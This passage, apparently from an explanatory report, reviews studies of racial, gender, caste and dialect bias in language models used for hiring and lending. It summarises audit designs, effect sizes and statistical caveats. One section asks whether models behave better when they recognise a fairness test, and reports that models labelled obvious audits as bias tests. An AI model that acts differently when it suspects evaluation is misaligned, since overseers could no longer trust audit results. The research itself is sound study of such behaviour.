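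A high score here may partly reflect the models' knowledge of where the words come from rather than prejudice, because Straattaal emerged in neighbourhoods where migrants from Suriname, Morocco, Turkey and the Dutch Antilles had settled. When the researchers asked directly, GPT-5.1 and Claude explicitly made the same association, rating Straattaal as more typical of people with a migration background by about 50 points on a 100-point scale.

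*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports a pattern closer to GPT-4's. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, showed no bias when researchers asked them directly, but in the word association test they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

### When the cue is how a person writes

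All these tests give the model a name or a group label. The language of an application or a social media post can also reveal the writer's background. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammatical rules. They compared 2,019 AAE tweets with their translations into standardised American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because speakers of different dialects often write about different subjects.

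The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with a given adjective. The strength of the association is the average, over many tweets, of:

log [ P(adjective | AAE tweet) / P(adjective | standard tweet) ]

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after the AAE version and 0.1% after the translation. The ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive, so the model associates "lazy" more with AAE, even though the prompt never mentions race.

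Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-2 and two other older models associated African American English (AAE) most strongly with adjectives that included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which Americans also chose for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the leading adjectives were all positive, such as "brilliant", when the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly, but all negative when dialect was the only cue to race.

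GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on people's ratings of its answers, openly stated more favourable stereotypes than GPT-3, but the stereotypes that appeared through dialect did not clearly change. Larger models understood African American English better but showed stronger prejudice against it. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing cannot fully explain the prejudice against African American English.

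Dialect also affected the models' choices. They matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a single tweet by the defendant, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standardised English. When the researchers told the models that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% with standardised English. Real trials don't work like this, and the tweets weren't evidence of a crime. The gaps show that dialect can influence a model's choice when it has no other information, but they don't show how much dialect would matter alongside an employment history or a witness statement.

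The follow-up study *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found the same prejudice in later models. It had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, from intelligence to rudeness. When the models saw one tweet at a time, most of the gaps were small to moderate. They rated the standardised English tweets as more articulate by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations of the difference between paired scores, but the gap for determination was negligible.

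The gaps generally grew when the models rated both versions side by side. They were about 52% larger on average in DeepSeek-V3, but some Llama models did not show a consistent increase. The models rated the tweets themselves, so informal wording may account for part of the gap in "sophistication", though it explains less of the gap in traits such as intelligence.

The two studies found different effects when the prompt named the group. Hofmann and colleagues got more positive answers when they named African Americans. Kondapally and colleagues found that telling the models which tweet was in AAE often made the bias worse, especially in side-by-side ratings. The results are not directly comparable, though, because Hofmann's team replaced the dialect with a racial label, while Kondapally's team added a label to text that still contained the dialect.

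Post-training may not address dialect bias because its examples rarely include dialect. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common sets of training examples don't teach a model to treat speakers of AAE and standardised English alike. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research that found AAE in 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major collections of training text. The programs that score a model's answers during post-training also tended to give lower scores to texts in AAE.

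### Does a biased association predict a biased decision?

The word association test requires a model to write "Julia" or "Ben" after "wedding", though neither answer is correct. A model might choose "Julia" because it holds the stereotype that men are bad at planning weddings, or because it treats the exercise as a puzzle about conventional pairings. On BBQ, it could answer that there was not enough information. This difference in allowed answers could explain part of the contrast between GPT-4's clean benchmark results and its stereotyped word lists.

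In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) had GPT-4o invent characters of a given sex, race or political outlook, then decide what each would do in situations such as a flood warning. The decisions differed significantly between groups in 11 of 12 cases. In one, 99 of the 100 Asian characters obeyed advice not to join a protest, while none of the Black characters did. When the researchers instead described a decision and asked which group the person probably belonged to, they found a significant bias in only one of 12 cases. But the two results are hard to compare, because the direct question allowed the answer "unknown", while the simulated characters had to act.

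Li and colleagues could also draw six predictions from research on real people, and the model's choices matched the direction of all six. Women do evacuate more often than men, for instance. But the simulation exaggerates such differences, so it would mislead anyone who used it to plan for a flood. Still, predicting a character's behavior is a different task from deciding whether a real person deserves a job.

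*The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not*, by Wagh and Srivastava (2025), avoids the forced choice by keeping BBQ's option to answer that there isn't enough information. They rewrote the questions so that names, clothes or relationships hint at a person's identity instead of stating it. For example, "a gay man" became Paul, "who attended with his husband". GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 87.8% on questions about sexual orientation and from 96.8% to 90.7% on race. It rose by 2.4 points on religion and 1.4 points on social class.

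The model was more likely to pick someone despite insufficient evidence when the prompt only hinted at identity, so forced choice cannot fully explain the earlier results. But the accuracy figures do not show whether each extra mistake followed a stereotype. Some of the rewrites also changed the evidence. For example, one replaced "a man and a woman" with the names Taylor and Morgan, which barely indicate anyone's sex.

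A model's apparent bias can also depend on which questions it declines. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), from the AI security company Enkrypt AI, gave seven models seven kinds of task. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the prompts that asked it to choose openly between groups, but picked the stereotyped option every time it answered. On sentence completions, it refused 1.6% of prompts, and 57% of its answers were stereotyped. These results support the conclusion that one test cannot establish how biased a model is. Kumar and colleagues conclude more broadly that post-training hides bias on obvious tests, but GPT-5.4-mini gave a larger share of stereotyped answers when it was openly asked to choose between groups.

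*What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a blog post about an early version of the study by Bai and colleagues, similarly argues that there are so many possible prompts that a determined researcher can usually find some that produce a large effect, and that nobody has agreed which prompts should count as typical. The later studies support this. In the Dutch study, scores rose when the prompt named the language varieties and ethnic groups, and fell when it told the model to answer as a Straattaal speaker. In the flood simulation, the differences by sex and race disappeared when the researchers left out the detailed character descriptions.

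Bai and colleagues tested the link with decisions more directly by having GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. They found that each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group by about 2.68. If the odds were even at a score of 0, 73% of decisions would go against that group at a score of 1, and about 60% at a score of 0.43, as in the science example.

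This link may overstate how well a word test predicts decisions elsewhere. A model chooses each word based on the text before it, so writing "Ben" after "management" could itself push GPT-4 towards giving Ben the management workshop. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that they built the decisions to mirror the word lists. A test of associations between women and weddings may predict who the model picks to lead a wedding workshop but predict little about how it would judge Donna's application to supervise a warehouse.

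GPT-4's decisions were also less biased when it considered one person at a time. It responded favourably 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science, compared with 100% for the humanities. It was still less willing to give an unfavourable option to a member of an advantaged group than to anyone else. Together with the side-by-side dialect ratings, this suggests that a company may get more biased results by asking a model to choose between Donna and Greg than by having it score each separately.

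### Does "implicit" mean anything for a model?

Lin and Li describe implicit bias in models as "subtle, unconscious, and automatic", words that psychologists developed for people. Cohen and Kincaid reject that reading, arguing that models have no attitudes or beliefs and that a score only describes how a model's answers change under particular conditions.

Oldenhof and colleagues doubt that the word association test measures implicit attitudes, even in people. They gave it to 40 Dutch speakers, who averaged 0.84, close to the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, every answer fitted the stereotype. The participants had probably noticed that the list contained two kinds of words and sorted them deliberately. The IAT measures speed to prevent this, but here people had time to think. Oldenhof and colleagues therefore prefer to call the test "indirect".

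Bai and colleagues say they aim only to borrow methods that work on observable behaviour, not to anthropomorphise models. Like Greenwald and Lai, they use "implicit" to mean indirectly measured, not unconscious. They warn against comparing a model's score with a person's IAT score.

They also don't think every model should score zero. A model with no knowledge of stereotypes might fail to recognise one in a text it was supposed to check. They recommend the word association test as an early warning of where to look for unfair decisions.

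## Do language models discriminate when screening job applicants?

Researchers can run a correspondence audit on a model by submitting Donna's application once under her name and once under Greg's. Only the name changes, so any difference in the model's answers must come from the name or from chance.

Studies disagree, in large part because researchers gave the models different tasks. When recent models accept or score applicants, the gaps are mostly small and favour women and Black applicants more often than men and white applicants. But one audit found a strong preference for white names, another found that models estimate lower salaries for women, and a large test of 2026 models found no reliable gap by race or sex.

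### One paired test, step by step

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models that eight companies released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and made up four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They showed each model one advertisement and one candidate at a time, and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should go on to a phone interview.

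The oldest model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. It gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs, and those pairs reveal nothing about which group it favours. In the other 1,396 pairs, it accepted only one of the two:

- In 953 pairs, it accepted only the candidate with the white name.
- In 443 pairs, it accepted only the candidate with the Black name.

The callback gap is the difference between these counts, divided by the total number of pairs:

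(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

If race made no difference, the split pairs should divide about evenly, like the results of 1,396 coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so 186 is very strong evidence of a difference. Because the four pairs for each advertisement may resemble one another, Gao and colleagues also recalculated the gap many times with random samples of the advertisements. This gave a plausible range for the gap of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

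How serious such a gap is depends on how many candidates the model accepts. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, which works out to roughly 92% of those with white names and 90% of those with Black names. The ratio of those two rates is about 0.98, well above the four-fifths threshold. But the model rejected about 10% of the candidates with Black names and 8% of those with white names, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter.

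### How the results differ between models

Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no detectable gap. Two of the nine gaps are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

Gao and colleagues also compared men and women, using 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models, ten favoured women and two showed no detectable gap. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

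| Model | Released | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | None detected | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
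| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 1.04 for Black names | 0.63 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | None detected | None detected |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

All the models had the same task and the same candidates, so these differences come from the models. The largest gap would also matter under the four-fifths rule. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only 25% of candidates, so its gap of 5.80 points means it accepted about 28% of the women and 22% of the men. The men's rate is about 79% of the women's, just below the rule's 80% threshold.

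Even when a model accepts Black and white candidates at nearly the same rate, many of its individual decisions can be arbitrary. GPT-oss-120b accepted only 13% of candidates. In 2,803 pairs of equally qualified candidates, it accepted just one of the two, choosing the Black name 1,421 times and the white name 1,382 times. On these figures, that happened in about six of every ten pairs where it accepted anyone. Neither race gained overall, but the rejected candidates in these pairs missed an interview because of their particular name or random variation in the model's answers.

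Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias. They did not test this explanation, and a single model from 2023 is not enough to show how models of that year generally behaved. They also allowed only one-word answers and turned off reasoning in models that had it. An employer who lets a model compare the candidate's experience with the job before it decides may get different results.

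### Why a search model may favour white names

Some hiring systems use a language model as a search engine, with the job description as the query and the résumés as the documents, instead of asking it to judge applicants. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three such models with 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions. Each model turned every text into a vector, as GloVe did with single words. Wilson and Caliskan then measured the cosine similarity between each résumé and each job description, and selected the top 10% of résumés for each job.

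Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, added names to résumés and checked whether each group made up its fair share of those selected. Across three models and nine occupations, they ran 27 tests for race and 27 for sex. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% of the tests for sex and women's in 11.1%. Black men did worst. The models never favoured them over white men, and favoured them over Black women in only 14.8% of tests.

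These percentages measure how often there was a significant difference, not how large it was. A preference for white names in 85.1% of tests does not mean white applicants were 85% more likely to be selected.

The result also depends on how common the names are. In the main test, Wilson and Caliskan used white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they matched the names by frequency in a different way, the favoured race could change. Some of the apparent racial bias may be a preference for familiar names. Applicants with unusual names would still be at a disadvantage, but the remedy would be different.

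The three search models were built on Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral's own models to rate candidates and found no such preference for white applicants. If anything, the models rated white applicants slightly lower. The difference probably has more to do with later training, the task or the choice of names than with the text Mistral-7B was first trained on. But the two audits also used different résumés, so comparing them cannot separate these causes.

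### How one model received four different verdicts

Gaebler and colleagues obtained real applications for teaching jobs from a Texas school district through a public records request. They made eight versions of each of 801 applications, changing the names, pronouns and other cues to suggest one of four racial groups and one of two sexes. Eight models, including GPT-3.5, gave each version a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5 based on the résumé and a transcript of the candidate's interview answers.

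The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes the same pattern in a larger set of 11 models, where the differences were often just a few percentage points.

Gaebler and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with reworded prompts, without the interview transcripts, and with an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidelines. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The pattern persisted each time. The eight models they tested included GPT-4 and Claude 2, both from 2023, so the preference for white names that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo was not a general feature of that year's models.

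The Texas audit also shows why changing the names was necessary. Among the real applicants, GPT-3.5 was more likely to give a 5 to women and to Black and Hispanic applicants. But white applicants were more likely to get at least a 4, and there was almost no difference in who got at least a 3, so an employer could reach opposite conclusions by moving the cutoff. These comparisons were imprecise, and they could not separate bias from real differences between the applicants.

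An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They assigned the names, experience, education and skills at random. Compared with white men, the average scores were:

- 0.379 points higher for Black women
- 0.223 points higher for white women
- 0.303 points lower for Black men

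An analysis by race alone would have shown Black applicants scoring only 0.074 points lower than white applicants, because the advantage for Black women nearly cancelled the penalty for Black men.

GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five, so an average difference of 0.3 points out of 100 could mean that about 6% of applicants lost five points each and the rest lost nothing. Some of those applicants would fall below an employer's cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of applicants passed, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than white men, while white women were 1.4 points more likely and Black women 1.7 points more likely.

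*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men. These results cover entry-level jobs and résumés in a standard format, which are simpler than many real applications.

Salary estimates, by contrast, favored men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models, including GPT-3.5, 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. They told each model to act as an ordinary recruiter in some requests and as a senior personnel expert in others. In both roles, all five models estimated average salaries that were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

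These versions differed in titles, pronouns and typically male or female descriptions, as well as names. In one example, the woman was an "understanding" people manager, and the man was a "technical" lead. When the researchers gave both sexes the same descriptions in 300 résumés, the man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the full gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

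Since all four audits included GPT-3.5, their results can be set side by side:

| Audit | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Result by sex | Result by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Accept or reject a short profile | Favoured men | Favoured white names |
| An and colleagues | Score a résumé from 0 to 100 | Favoured women | Lower scores for Black men, higher for Black women |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate a teaching application from 1 to 5 | Favoured women | Favoured minority applicants |
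| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Higher estimates for men | Less consistent than the result by sex |

The researchers may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but that is unlikely to explain the whole contrast, because GPT-4o-mini shows a similar one. It accepted women more often than men in the audit by Gao and colleagues, but in the audit by Keita and colleagues its average salary estimate was $899 higher for the male version.

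A possible reason is that a model asked to estimate a salary may predict what employers actually pay, and men earn more on average. A request to accept or reject a candidate is more obviously a test of fair treatment. A company that uses one model for both tasks could therefore find that the model selects Donna for an interview but recommends a lower salary for her than for Greg.

The amount of information besides the name may also affect bias, though the evidence is mixed. Wilson and Caliskan found that shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger part of the text, could increase the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%. But adding details doesn't always reduce bias. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic context produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

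### Do the results hold in Japan and India?

A preference for women could reflect American debates about equality that entered the models' training. Japan is a useful test because women hold only about 11% of managerial positions there. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and gave each 12 male and 12 female Japanese names. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs at invented Japanese companies.

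Women scored 0.162 points higher than men on average. The preference was clearest in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but too small to be statistically significant in Llama 3.3 70B. The models also rated women higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture and favoured them for all four jobs, including doctor and secretary.

When the researchers removed the names, the gap almost disappeared. This was inevitable because the male and female versions were then identical, and any remaining difference was random. The result confirms that the models were responding to the names but doesn't explain why they preferred women. The résumés also describe American careers that Claude had converted into the Japanese format, so the test reflects Japanese applicants less closely than it appears to.

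In India, surnames can reveal caste. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on résumés for 14 jobs. They compared other surnames with those associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have special protection under India's constitution. They found no significant association between the type of surname and the models' scores.

Individual scores could still differ sharply. For the same weakened résumé for an IT job, one model gave 55 to "Pooja Nadar", whose surname is from the protected group, and 78 to "Pooja Duraisamy". Both had scored 85 with the full version. In another case, a different model gave the higher score to the protected surname. Examples like these can make a model look severely biased when there is no consistent difference between the groups.

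The same four models did associate caste with occupation. When Roy and colleagues asked them to invent names for people in various jobs, 8% to 11% of the surnames came from the protected groups, which make up about 29% of India's population. The models also gave orthopaedic surgeons almost only male names. Yet they showed no consistent caste gap when comparing a specific résumé with a job description, which is direct evidence that an association need not change a decision.

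Roy and colleagues also tested names from five groups in the United States. One model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, gave significantly different scores in 29 comparisons between groups, while the other three showed no significant differences. In one case, the median score for the same surgeon's résumé was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. All four models had the same task, so the difference between Nemotron and the others comes from the model.

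None of these audits isolates the effect of the country. The Japanese audit found a preference for women and the Indian audit found no caste gap, but they used different models, jobs and kinds of name, so their different results are not evidence of a national difference. The Japanese results show that models can also favor women outside English-language hiring.

### A test built to explain the disagreement

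In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) investigated whether question format could explain the conflicting findings. Martin Lukk had asked models to decide who should receive charitable aid. The models favoured minority applicants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some minority applicants when they ranked appeals side by side. If the same were true of hiring, an employer could reverse a bias just by changing the format.

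Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. They used 12 job applications, 12 credit applications and 12 descriptions of emergency patients, each with 40 different names. The models had to judge them in three ways:

1. Rate one case from 1 to 5.
2. Decide yes or no on one case, for example whether to shortlist an applicant, approve credit or send a patient to urgent care.
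3. Rank four cases, with ties allowed.

The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian people with white people, and women with men. They made these four comparisons for each combination of three formats and three subjects, which gave 36 tests. Even if names had no effect, about two of the 36 would probably look significant at the usual 5% level, so the researchers corrected for this. None of the differences remained significant, and the reversal between rating and ranking did not appear.

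A null result is useful only if the test could have found a real bias. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added gaps to the rankings of emergency patients. When they added a gap of 0.50, they recovered 0.48, and when they added 0.25, they recovered 0.19. But they could not distinguish the result from zero after adding a gap of 0.10, so this part of the audit could miss a small bias.

The uncorrected results also lean slightly towards Black applicants. The table shows how much higher the models rated Black people than white people, and the smallest difference in rank that the audit could reliably detect:

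| Subject | Difference in rating, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Smallest detectable difference in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.047 | 0.074 positions |
| Lending | 0.045 | 0.132 positions |
| Emergency care | 0.003 | 0.232 positions |

The gaps in hiring and lending ratings are each just distinguishable from zero, and Vohra and Ravikiran accept that a reader could see them as a small but consistent advantage. Their results therefore conflict less with those of Gao and colleagues than they first appear to. Both audits included Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' larger audit and rated Black applicants very slightly, but not significantly, higher in the smaller one. Gao and colleagues had 24,024 pairs for each model, so they could detect gaps that an audit with 480 hiring ratings for each model would probably miss.

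### How position in a list changes the result

In the ranking test, a model ranked the first applicant on the list an average of 0.11 positions higher than it otherwise would have. This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex. The difference between these effects is too uncertain to show that list order matters more than race or sex, but list order appears to matter at least as much.

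Rozado (2026) found a similar pattern in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank. He had 20 models choose between two people for benefits such as a promotion or a university place. They chose the woman 56.4% of the time and the person listed first 57.2% of the time. Differences between ethnic groups were tiny, and disappeared when he left out the label stating each person's ethnicity. For harms such as a layoff, the models chose men 51.3% of the time, close to an even split.

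Suppose an auditor always lists Donna before Greg. A model that tends to pick the first person would then appear to favour women, even if it ignored names. Rozado avoided this problem by showing each pair of documents twice, with the sexes swapped. When an employer submits a list only once, an applicant may benefit just from being near the top.

Models sometimes favour résumés that come later. In the Indian audit, all four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first, so the order could outweigh the qualifications. Roy and colleagues found the same preference for later places when the models chose from a list of four.

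Making a model choose between candidates may also create gaps that do not appear when it rates them separately. Rozado required models to choose one candidate, and he cites an earlier study in which models treated men and women more equally when they assessed each résumé alone. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties because a model forced to rank identical applications can only do so arbitrarily. They acknowledge that forced ranking might explain part of the reversal in the charity study, so their result does not apply to systems that require a strict order.

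An audit can also appear to find discrimination because its groups received different résumés. This happened in the researchers' own audit, in a test with reworded instructions. Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants, but the schedule for this test had given Black names to weaker applications more often. In the original ratings, the applications later given Black names averaged 2.96, and those later given white names averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared the same applications, the gap fell to 0.01 points.

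### Do models behave better when they recognise a test?

Vohra and Ravikiran gave language models four copies of one application under names from four racial groups, and the models ranked all four applicants equally every time. This setup is an obvious test of fairness. When the researchers later showed each model the request it had received and asked what it was for, the models always chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options. When asked to answer in their own words, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

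The models also gave equal ranks to four copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and described those as fairness tests just as often, so the results do not show that the models were hiding a preference. Equal ranks are a sensible response to otherwise identical applications, whether or not a model suspects a test. This kind of audit therefore cannot show how a model treats different groups when applicants also differ in other ways.

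Vohra and Ravikiran also tried to disguise the purpose of the test by using lists of four applications of different quality. They rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often with strong and weak applications. The models still chose the fairness option for 70% of these lists. But they also chose it for 74% of similar lists with no racial contrast, so the question itself probably prompted the answer. When the models used their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised lists as fairness or bias tests.

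For single applications, that figure was 0%. This is somewhat reassuring about the audit by Gao and colleagues, in which models also saw one candidate at a time, but it is not conclusive. What a model later writes about a request may not reveal everything that affected its original answer.

### What the null result excludes

Across the five models, Black and white applicants' chances of being shortlisted differed by about 0.2 percentage points, and a gap of more than about half a point in either direction is unlikely. This rules out an average gap as large as the 2.12 points Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo, at least for these 12 applications. A single model could still have a larger gap than the average.

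Vohra and Ravikiran decided in advance to test ratings and rankings for effects as large as those in the charity study. They could rule out a rating advantage of 0.090 points for Black applicants in all three subjects. With extra data, they could also rule out a ranking penalty of 0.067 positions in hiring, but not in lending or emergency care, where the ranking tests were less precise. Those tests could therefore have missed a moderate bias in how a model ranks borrowers or patients.

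The yes-or-no hiring test could reliably detect differences of about 0.47 percentage points or more, but smaller gaps could matter too. A gap of 0.4 points might go undetected and still mean 4,000 fewer invitations for every million applications from a group.

The main tests also had reasoning turned off, except in Gemini, which does not allow this. With reasoning turned on in two of the models, the rating advantage for Black applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. Reasoning may therefore reduce the gap, but two models and one type of decision are not enough to be sure.

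An application can also reveal someone's background through details other than their name. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a system that deleted every name would pass a name-based audit, even if these other details led it to treat groups differently. A model could give Donna and Greg the same low score because of the two-year gap for family care, but women as a group would still lose more interviews than men if they take such breaks more often.

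## Do language models discriminate in lending?

Suppose Donna gets the supervisor's job and applies for a mortgage. The lender has to decide whether to approve her and what interest rate to charge, so it could approve her and still treat her unequally through the rate. It will also get clearer feedback than an employer does, because it is easier to tell whether Donna pays on time than whether she is a good supervisor.

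In a 2024 experiment, language models recommended worse terms for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, especially when the application stated the applicant's race. Two later tests that changed only the applicant's name found no reliable gap in approvals. But some small models refuse more applications when the input shows that a neighbourhood has a larger minority population. There is little public evidence that lenders use language models to make these decisions.

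### How a model can produce unequal results without seeing race

A large gap in refusal rates between groups does not prove discrimination. In 2023, US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants, according to figures cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). Applicants also differ in credit scores and debts. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022) found that such risk factors explain most of the racial gaps in refusals, leaving one or two percentage points unexplained. Government automated underwriting systems, which don't use race as an input, also approve minority applicants less often.

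A model can respond to race indirectly through a proxy variable, which is information that partly reveals something missing from the model's input. Postcodes and credit histories can be proxies for race, and Donna's two-year gap for family care could be a proxy for sex.

A hypothetical lender uses a model whose only inputs are credit scores and postcodes. Borrowers in the south of the city have defaulted more often, so the model requires a score of 700 there and 640 in the north. The lender receives applications from 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people. In both groups, and in both parts of the city, 80% of applicants score at least 640 and 50% score at least 700.

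| | Live in the north | Live in the south | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 800 | 200 | 640 + 100 = 740 |
| Black applicants | 300 | 700 | 240 + 350 = 590 |

The model approves 74% of white applicants and 59% of Black applicants, although their credit scores are equally good. The approval rate for Black applicants is just under 80% of the rate for white applicants, which the four-fifths rule would treat as a warning sign in employment.

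The postcode rule makes financial sense if people in the south default more often than people in the north with the same score. The stricter cutoff then reflects a real risk, though it may still seem unfair to judge people by where they live. If both groups repay equally well, perhaps because the old defaults followed a factory closure, the lender is turning away good customers. The lender can check this only among the people it approved, because it never learns whether the others would have repaid.

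Changing or deleting the applicants' names would not affect any of the decisions in this example. But a model that reacts to names could treat two neighbours with identical finances differently.

### What earlier statistical models did

Lenders used statistical models long before chatbots existed. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used US mortgage data to compare traditional models for predicting default with machine-learning models, which can find more complicated patterns. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than other borrowers to gain from the newer models.

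Better prediction can widen a racial gap in interest rates. Suppose an old model gives 100 borrowers the same 6% risk of default, and a new one correctly separates them into 50 with a 3% risk and 50 with a 9% risk. The average risk is unchanged, but a lender that sets rates by risk would now charge half of the borrowers less and the other half more. If Black borrowers are more likely than others to be in the riskier half, the racial gap in rates grows. Fuster and colleagues also consider whether a flexible model could widen the gap by inferring race from a combination of permitted variables.

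Fuster and colleagues estimated that the better predictions would probably raise approvals in every group, while average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. In *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Hurtado and Sakong (2024) found a similar contrast in real lending, where automated underwriting was associated with smaller racial gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in cost. An audit of approvals alone would miss the gaps in cost.

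Moving loan applications online has not removed unequal pricing. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compared borrowers who posed equivalent risks and estimated that Latino and Black borrowers paid over $450 million a year in extra interest. On mortgages backed by the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gaps were similar at financial technology ("fintech") lenders and other lenders. On mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, fintech lenders had smaller gaps in some periods.

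Repayment records allow a more direct check. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should earn roughly the same return, so an unusually profitable group has probably paid too much. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 79,251 personal loans that a US fintech platform made in 2019 without human involvement. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1%, and loans to men 8.3%.

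The platform's pricing favoured Black borrowers and worked against women. Coots and colleagues traced this to a model that did not use race or sex. It underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers built their own version of the model from its data. Adding race and sex to the model would correct the errors, but US fair lending law forbids it.

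### The 2024 mortgage experiment

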